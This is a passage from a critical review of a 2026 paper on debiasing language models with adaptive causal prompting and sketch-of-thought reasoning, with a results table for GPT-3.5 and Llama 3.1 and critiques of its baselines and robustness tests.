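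*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of adjustment. A small classifier sorts each question by type. Mathematics problems get the standard adjustment, and questions that require combining facts from documents get the conditional one. For commonsense questions and claims, the choice depends on whether the prompt includes outside knowledge.

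The method also reduces computation by having the model write short sketches of its reasoning, with equations or key words instead of full sentences. It uses nine sketches, four clusters and three answers per cluster, so it needs 21 responses per item instead of 120. To make the sketches differ, it raises the temperature in steps from 0 to 2.

Li and colleagues defend the assumption of a single confounder much as Zhang and colleagues do. They say that models tend to begin well and fail at the end, which they take as a sign of one dominant influence on the answer. But several influences could produce the same pattern, and the location of an error doesn't show its cause.

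The table shows some of their results in percent. Symmetric FEVER is the only one of these datasets built to remove a known cue.

| Model and dataset | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Symmetric FEVER | 53.0 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5, Symmetric FEVER | 54.6 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 30.8 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 62.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 |

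The adaptive version usually scored higher than Causal Prompting, though not for GPT-3.5 on mathematics. It also scored far higher than self-consistency, but that baseline seems too weak. On Symmetric FEVER, GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% with self-consistency here and 78.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 scored 30.8%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 82.4% for the older Llama 3 model of the same size. Differences in prompts, test items or answer extraction could explain these gaps, but such low baseline scores make it hard to tell how much the method improves on well-run self-consistency.

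They also tested robustness on HotpotQA by replacing one piece of evidence with unrelated text. For GPT-3.5, exact-match accuracy fell from 61.3% to 37.7% with the adaptive version and from 57.1% to 34.6% with Causal Prompting. The adaptive version remained more accurate, but its drop was about a point larger. Replacing evidence is a poor test of reliance on cues, because a question can become impossible to answer without the missing evidence.

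A second test only shuffled the order of the evidence. Accuracy fell by 1 point with the adaptive version and by 6 with Causal Prompting, but rose from 40.5% to 52.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. That 12-point gain suggests that something other than robustness affected the scores, such as unstable answer formats or a small test set.

The shorter reasoning can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced the sketches with full chains of thought, GPT-3.5's accuracy on Symmetric FEVER rose from 79.5% to 83.2%. This gain was larger than the adaptive version's gain over Causal Prompting on that dataset.
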